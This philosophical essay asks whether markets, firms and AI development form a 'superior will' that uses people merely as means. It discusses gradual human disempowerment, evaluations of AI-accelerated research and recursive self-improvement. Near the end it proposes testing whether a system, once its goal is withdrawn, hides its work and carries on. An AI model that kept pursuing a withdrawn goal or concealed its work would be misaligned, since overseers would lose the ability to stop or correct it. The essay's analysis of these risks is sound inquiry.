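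### What "superior will" could mean

People could mean at least three things by the phrase:

- **Literal:** the process is an agent with aims of its own.
- **Structural:** competition produces results that nobody chose, and "will" is a figure of speech for this.
- **Ownership:** the phrase hides owners and commanders who have names and could have chosen differently.

The psychologist William James suggested a test in 1890 that helps with the literal reading. Iron filings move towards a magnet, he wrote, much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find a way round it. So one reason to call something an agent is that it pursues the same end by different means when an obstacle blocks it.

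Markets seem to pass this test, because money tends to move into another kind of lending when a government restricts one kind. But each lender's search for profit explains the whole movement without a further agent above the lenders.

A firm is a better candidate. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can hold views that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers agree that their firm should keep a trading program running only if it is both legal and profitable:

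| | Is it legal? | Is it profitable? | Keep it running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers would switch the program off. But if they vote separately on legality and profit and let those results decide, the program stays on. They may have good reason to vote this way, because it keeps the firm's decisions consistent with the reasons it gives for them. In this sense the firm's will differs from its managers' wills. It is hardly superior to the managers, who could change the procedure tomorrow, but it looks more like a superior will to the traders under them, who have no vote.

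AI agents can pass James's test too, since many try another route when their first fails. But somebody normally gives an agent its goal. Good evidence for a literal will above people would be a system that kept pursuing an aim after its makers, owners and users had all tried to make it stop.

### Results that nobody chose

The most developed version of the structural reading comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power and without anyone planning it. Their argument has six steps:

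1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may produce those results more effectively than people do.
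5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company spends its profits on influencing the law.
6. People could therefore become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second step matters most. Kulveit and his colleagues use the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because some employer needs her labour. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If firms no longer needed her labour, they would have less reason to produce what she wants. In his later post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit sums up the argument by saying that social systems serve people mostly because people are useful to them.

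States depend on people too. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a similar point about cultures, which have so far had to keep people economically productive, and so alive. An ideology that killed all its believers would die out unless machines could carry it on.

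Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people get richer while they lose influence, so the loss is easy to miss, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy, but it could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend on the government they used to fund, and it would have less need of their cooperation.

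This almost reverses the component thesis. Marx and Wiener objected that organisations use people as parts, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that organisations will stop needing them. Warehouse workers may hate being treated as parts, but they have some power as a group because the warehouse can't run without them. If robots replaced them all, they would no longer be treated as parts, but they would also lose that power, since nobody there would have to listen to them.

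### Objections to the structural account

Kulveit and colleagues rely on an analogy with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The historical evidence for this analogy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still answer to them if strong institutions already make it do so. But Norway still needs people to run its police and courts, and no country has yet tried to run these without people.

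Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely reacted. In these scenarios, feedback loops only make things worse, and hardly anyone fights back. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects people to argue, organise and resist as advanced AI approaches, and he thinks this conflict could change the course of events more than the technology does.

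He is right that people sometimes push back successfully, as they did in a small way with California's law on warehouse quotas. But Kulveit and colleagues had considered that people might notice and coordinate, and they answered that those who resist the pressure to automate will tend to lose out to those who don't. This answer is weak where one government can bind all the competitors, as California could for warehouses in the state. It is much stronger internationally, where two countries that expect to gain from autonomous weapons can hold up a treaty that most others want.

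Another objection is that people could have their own AI advisers. If a citizen's AI is as capable as a company's and represents her faithfully, it's not obvious why she should lose influence. But the company's AI would represent the company just as faithfully, and the company could probably afford more of it. Kulveit and colleagues say that civilisation can drift away from people's interests even if every AI does what it was told. Whether that happens would then depend heavily on who owned the AIs.

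### Owners and commanders with names

Some of those owners are easy to identify. Jedlička himself says that seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks, investors and government agencies. At Bridgewater, Ray Dalio wrote the principles that the firm's software was supposed to apply, and Russian commanders chose to test autonomous drones on a city. If we attribute either case to a superior will, we are likely to forget who gave the instructions.

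One way to tell the readings apart is to ask what would happen if somebody replaced the person in charge, or changed the rules under which everyone competes:

| Reading | New person, same rules | Same people, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The aim stays the same | The process finds a way round the rules |
| Structural | Little changes | The results change |
| Ownership | The results change | The owner looks for another way to the same end |

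Economists have come close to running the first of these experiments. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since such deaths have little to do with the state of the economy. They found that economic growth changed after autocrats died, but found no clear effect in democracies. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found in 2003 that managers who moved between large American companies took some of their habits with them, such as how readily they bought other firms. So the person at the top seems to make a difference, particularly where rules constrain her least.

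By this test, the race for speed in finance is structural. A trading firm that hired a more relaxed chief executive would still have to buy faster equipment or lose money, whereas a change in the exchange's rules would remove most of the reward for speed. Bridgewater fits the ownership reading better, because somebody else's principles would have led to different software.

Many decisions involve both human choice and competitive pressure. When an outside evaluator studied Anthropic in 2026, the company removed much of the evidence from the published report. It could have chosen otherwise, but its stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, so competition shaped the choice. A critic could fairly blame the company, though a new chief executive might well have made the same decision.

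### Is the process improving itself?

That evaluation bears on another of the critics' claims, that the process people serve improves itself. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If this loop needed no people, it would be the closest thing yet to a process that runs on its own account.

The evaluator was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the evaluation, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On those estimates, without AI the company would be improving its models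 about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed it. She notes that Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, after her post, the company said that it had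 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

Google's findings look different. In its safety report for the model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said people remained involved. According to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

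The 88% figure doesn't show how much faster engineers can work, because AI can also save time on changes that still need a person. If every change used to take an engineer the same time, and AI saved time only on the 12% that no longer need anyone, engineers would have 88% of their old work left and could go at most about 1.14 times as fast. But an engineer who spends ten minutes steering an AI through a job that once took her a day also counts among the 88%, and she has become far more productive.

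A month after the report, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the head of Google's AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. This need not contradict the report. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu also counts AI that assists human scientists as self-improvement, which is a fairly loose definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code changed and experiments run as well as the capability of the models, and a company could increase the first two without making better models.

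AI now does much of the work of improving AI, though people still direct that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck. Engineers therefore might not steer most changes for much longer.

None of this shows whose aims the process serves, since a system could become much better at designing its successors while still aiming only at what its owner asked for. Even a system that never improved could have aims its owner didn't want. Rapid self-improvement would matter to the argument about wills mainly because it would leave people less time to notice that the aims had changed. It would also make the engineers easier to replace, and on the structural account their usefulness is part of what gives them a say.

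### Means and mere means

Even if the process does have an aim from outside, in one of these senses, defenders of the component thesis still have to explain why serving that aim wrongs anyone. Secular critics usually turn to Kant, who says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always also as an end and never merely as a means.

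Kant's rule against treating people merely as means allows us to use them as means if we also treat them as ends. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, and the driver uses the passenger to pay his rent. Neither wrongs the other, since each can see and accept what the other is doing. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. The lender has aims of his own, and the borrower gets the money only by keeping him from acting on them.

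Kant himself applied the idea to soldiers. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he objected to standing armies because hiring men to kill or be killed seemed to him to use them as "mere machines and tools in the hand of another", meaning the state. He had no objection to citizens who trained voluntarily to defend their country.

His rule applies only if somebody is doing the using. The ownership reading and the literal one both identify a user, but on a purely structural reading there may be nobody, because a market that is only the sum of its traders has no end to use people for. A critic can't consistently say that nobody is in charge and also that somebody is using the workers merely as a means. She can still say that voters, exchanges and governments could change the rules and are wrong not to, but that accuses them of neglect or injustice, and they may never have used anyone.

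### Three tests

Philosophers disagree about when using a person becomes using them merely as a means. The simplest test is whether the person actually consented, but it gives wrong answers both when consent is missing and when it is given. A paramedic who treats an unconscious man without his consent doesn't use him merely as a means. The lender in Kant's example agreed to the loan, but he was cheated because the borrower never intended to repay it.

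The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks whether the person could consent, meaning whether she is in a position to accept or refuse what the other person is really doing, not whether we can imagine her saying yes. Lies and force take away that choice. Korsgaard considers a lender who sees through a borrower's false promise to repay and hands over the money anyway. He has made a gift, so even he has not agreed to a false promise. On her account, nobody can agree to be deceived, because anyone who knew enough to agree would no longer be deceived.

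Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), looks instead at the attitude of the person who uses another. We treat someone merely as a means if we regard her as a tool and would do to her whatever best served our aims. We don't if concern for her, or a moral belief, would hold us back when it mattered. Parfit's example is a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine and pays only because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble. Parfit thinks the gangster does nothing wrong in buying the coffee, so a bad attitude isn't enough to make an act wrong.

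The tests give conflicting results when we apply them to people inside automated systems, such as a conscript who must operate an automatic gun, a trader whose firm's model blocks any order that would take her above a limit, and a reviewer whom a contractor pays to approve targets, spending 20 seconds on each.

| | Did they agree? | Could they have refused? | Would the user ever put them first? |
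|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript | No | Only by going to prison | Depends on the commanders |
| Trader | Yes | Yes, if she knows the terms and can afford to leave | Depends on the firm |
| Reviewer | Yes | Not if the contractor hides what she is for | Doubtful at that pace |

Conscription fails both consent tests, but so does taxation. Kant would allow some compulsion. In an essay of 1793 he held that a law is just if a whole people could agree to it, and that a war tax is unjust if it falls on some landowners and spares others of the same rank. By that standard, a draft by lottery to repel an invasion might be acceptable, but a draft that took only the poor would not be. Parfit's test depends largely on what the army would give up for the conscript, so a commander who delays an attack to get one wounded man out isn't treating him merely as a means.

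The trader's limit wrongs nobody by itself. She knew about it when she took the job, and it may stop her from ruining the firm. But suppose the firm also records every order she turns down and secretly uses those decisions to train a program to replace her. She agreed to trade within limits, but not to this use of her judgment, and she can't refuse it because she doesn't know about it. If the firm told her, it would no longer be using her judgment without her knowledge, although she might still lose her job.

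The reviewer is the most revealing case because she agreed to the work and is paid for it, so nothing is wrong by the test of actual consent. If the contractor tells her that she protects civilians, but the pace makes checking impossible, her real function is to take the blame, which she was never in a position to agree to. But if she fully understands this and stays for the money, the contractor is no longer deceiving her, and she becomes an accomplice in whatever the strikes do.

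Kant's rule doesn't fit the people on her list very well. An army that kills a man because he is dangerous isn't using him as a means, since it would be just as satisfied if he had never existed. It would be using him if it bombed his house to frighten the neighbours. Asaro's argument that nobody considered his life is a better account of what may be wrong with killing him.

Of the three tests, Korsgaard's seems the most useful for judging organisations. Parfit's test depends on attitude, and a firm has no single attitude, whereas an outsider can find out what a worker knew and what happened to colleagues who refused. Korsgaard's test works less well for people in poverty. A woman whose only alternative is hunger may know exactly what the job involves and be formally free to turn it down, so we should also ask whether she could afford to refuse.

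### People who could refuse

An obvious objection is that armies, firms and bureaucracies have always used people as parts. Wiener recognised that pharaohs and cotton masters did so before software existed. If the objection is right, automation may add little to an old complaint.

The best reply is that earlier institutions depended on people who could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and those people can question or ignore orders. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. The crowds could not have won over an automated security force.

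But people refuse less often than this reply suggests. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward at first. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed some 1,500 people that day.

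Even rare refusals can matter when an order needs many people to carry it out. Suppose a criminal order needs ten people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody stops it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If machines take over eight of the ten jobs, the chance falls to about 10%. Both chances would be lower where a commander can replace a man who refuses, as often happens and as happened at Józefów. But soldiers also copy one another, and one refusal can set off a mutiny.

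The reply is partly right, because people were used as parts before automation. But those systems depended on people who could refuse, and their refusal sometimes saved people. Automation can remove that dependence. This is also a reason to keep people in jobs where they don't improve accuracy, but only if they could really refuse. Giving a reviewer 20 seconds for each name does little more to prevent a massacre than having no reviewer.

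### Vehicles that can disobey

Biology supplies the most literal example of people as instruments of a process with a different "aim". In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as survival machines for genes. Copies of a gene can last for thousands of generations, while each body that carries it, which he calls a vehicle, lasts only one. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, whatever this does to the vehicle.

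A gene's spread can conflict with the survival of the animal carrying it. Suppose a gene makes an animal give its life to save three of its siblings. Each sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene, so on average the sacrifice destroys one copy and saves one and a half. The gene can therefore spread even though the animal dies. Dawkins insists that genes don't want or foresee anything. In James's terms they are iron filings, and "selfish" describes only which of them survive.

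In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich compares genes to engineers on Earth, who can't steer a Mars rover in real time. Genes can't steer an animal from moment to moment either, so they build in some fixed responses, such as a taste for sugar, and in humans also a general ability to work out what to do. Stanovich calls this control on a long leash. Creatures with enough of that ability can form their own aims and notice when these differ from what their genes' survival would require. People who use contraception, for example, keep the pleasure that evolution attached to sex but avoid reproducing.

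Stanovich uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You want to survive until the twenty-fifth century by being frozen, so you put your capsule inside a robot that can find energy and avoid danger by itself. To cope with situations you can't foresee, the robot has to be clever and set its own goals. One day it may find that it would do better without the capsule. Stanovich points out that we are in the robot's position, though we naturally side with the sleeper. It isn't obvious that a robot that understood its situation would have a duty to give up its life for the person inside it.

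If this is right, we would not owe a process obedience just because it made us, even if it literally made us for a purpose. This counts against Land and the effective accelerationists, who argue that we should serve the process partly because it produced us. Dawkins had already written that only people can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators".

Stanovich warns that ideas, like genes, spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. A trader who works every weekend may have rejected the goals she inherited through her genes only to adopt her employer's. He recommends examining our desires a few at a time while relying on the rest, as sailors might rebuild a ship at sea plank by plank.

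The analogy with genes leaves out competition between the rebels and everyone else. A couple who decide against having children get what they wanted, but any inherited traits that inclined them to that choice will become rarer because other people have more children. In the same way, a firm that refuses to treat its staff as parts may lose business to a firm that does. An individual can reject the aims of a process on her own, but to change its course she usually needs rules that bind her competitors too.

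### Facts that could narrow the dispute

Better information could change people's minds on the question of fact. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. If people's wages and political influence fell as these numbers rose, in countries with very different leaders, that would favour the structural reading. If the results depended heavily on who owned the machines, the ownership reading would be more plausible. If protests and new laws kept pushing the numbers back down, Jedlička would have been right about resistance.

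An AI company could measure its dependence on AI directly by having some research teams, chosen at random, work for a month without the newest models. To test whether an AI system could literally be a superior will, testers could give it a goal, let it make plans and improve its own tools, and then have everyone with authority over it withdraw the goal. A system that stopped every time would be a poor candidate, while one that hid its work and carried on would be a much better candidate, though the testers would have to rule out a misunderstanding.

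An inspector could also settle much of the moral dispute in a particular workplace by checking records of what the contractor told its reviewers about their job, how many of them refused a target, and what happened next. If refusals stopped strikes and the reviewers kept their jobs, it would be hard to argue that the contractor used them merely as a means.

Some disagreement would remain even if the records were perfect. A reviewer might know exactly what her employer wants from her, have enough time, be free to refuse any target and be able to find other work easily. Her treatment would then pass Korsgaard's test. But Kant's rule also covers how people treat themselves, and Wiener thought it degrading for anyone to spend a life on a fixed function. Someone who shares Wiener's view may think the reviewer is wasting herself in a way no contract can fix, while someone else may think this is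 up to her.
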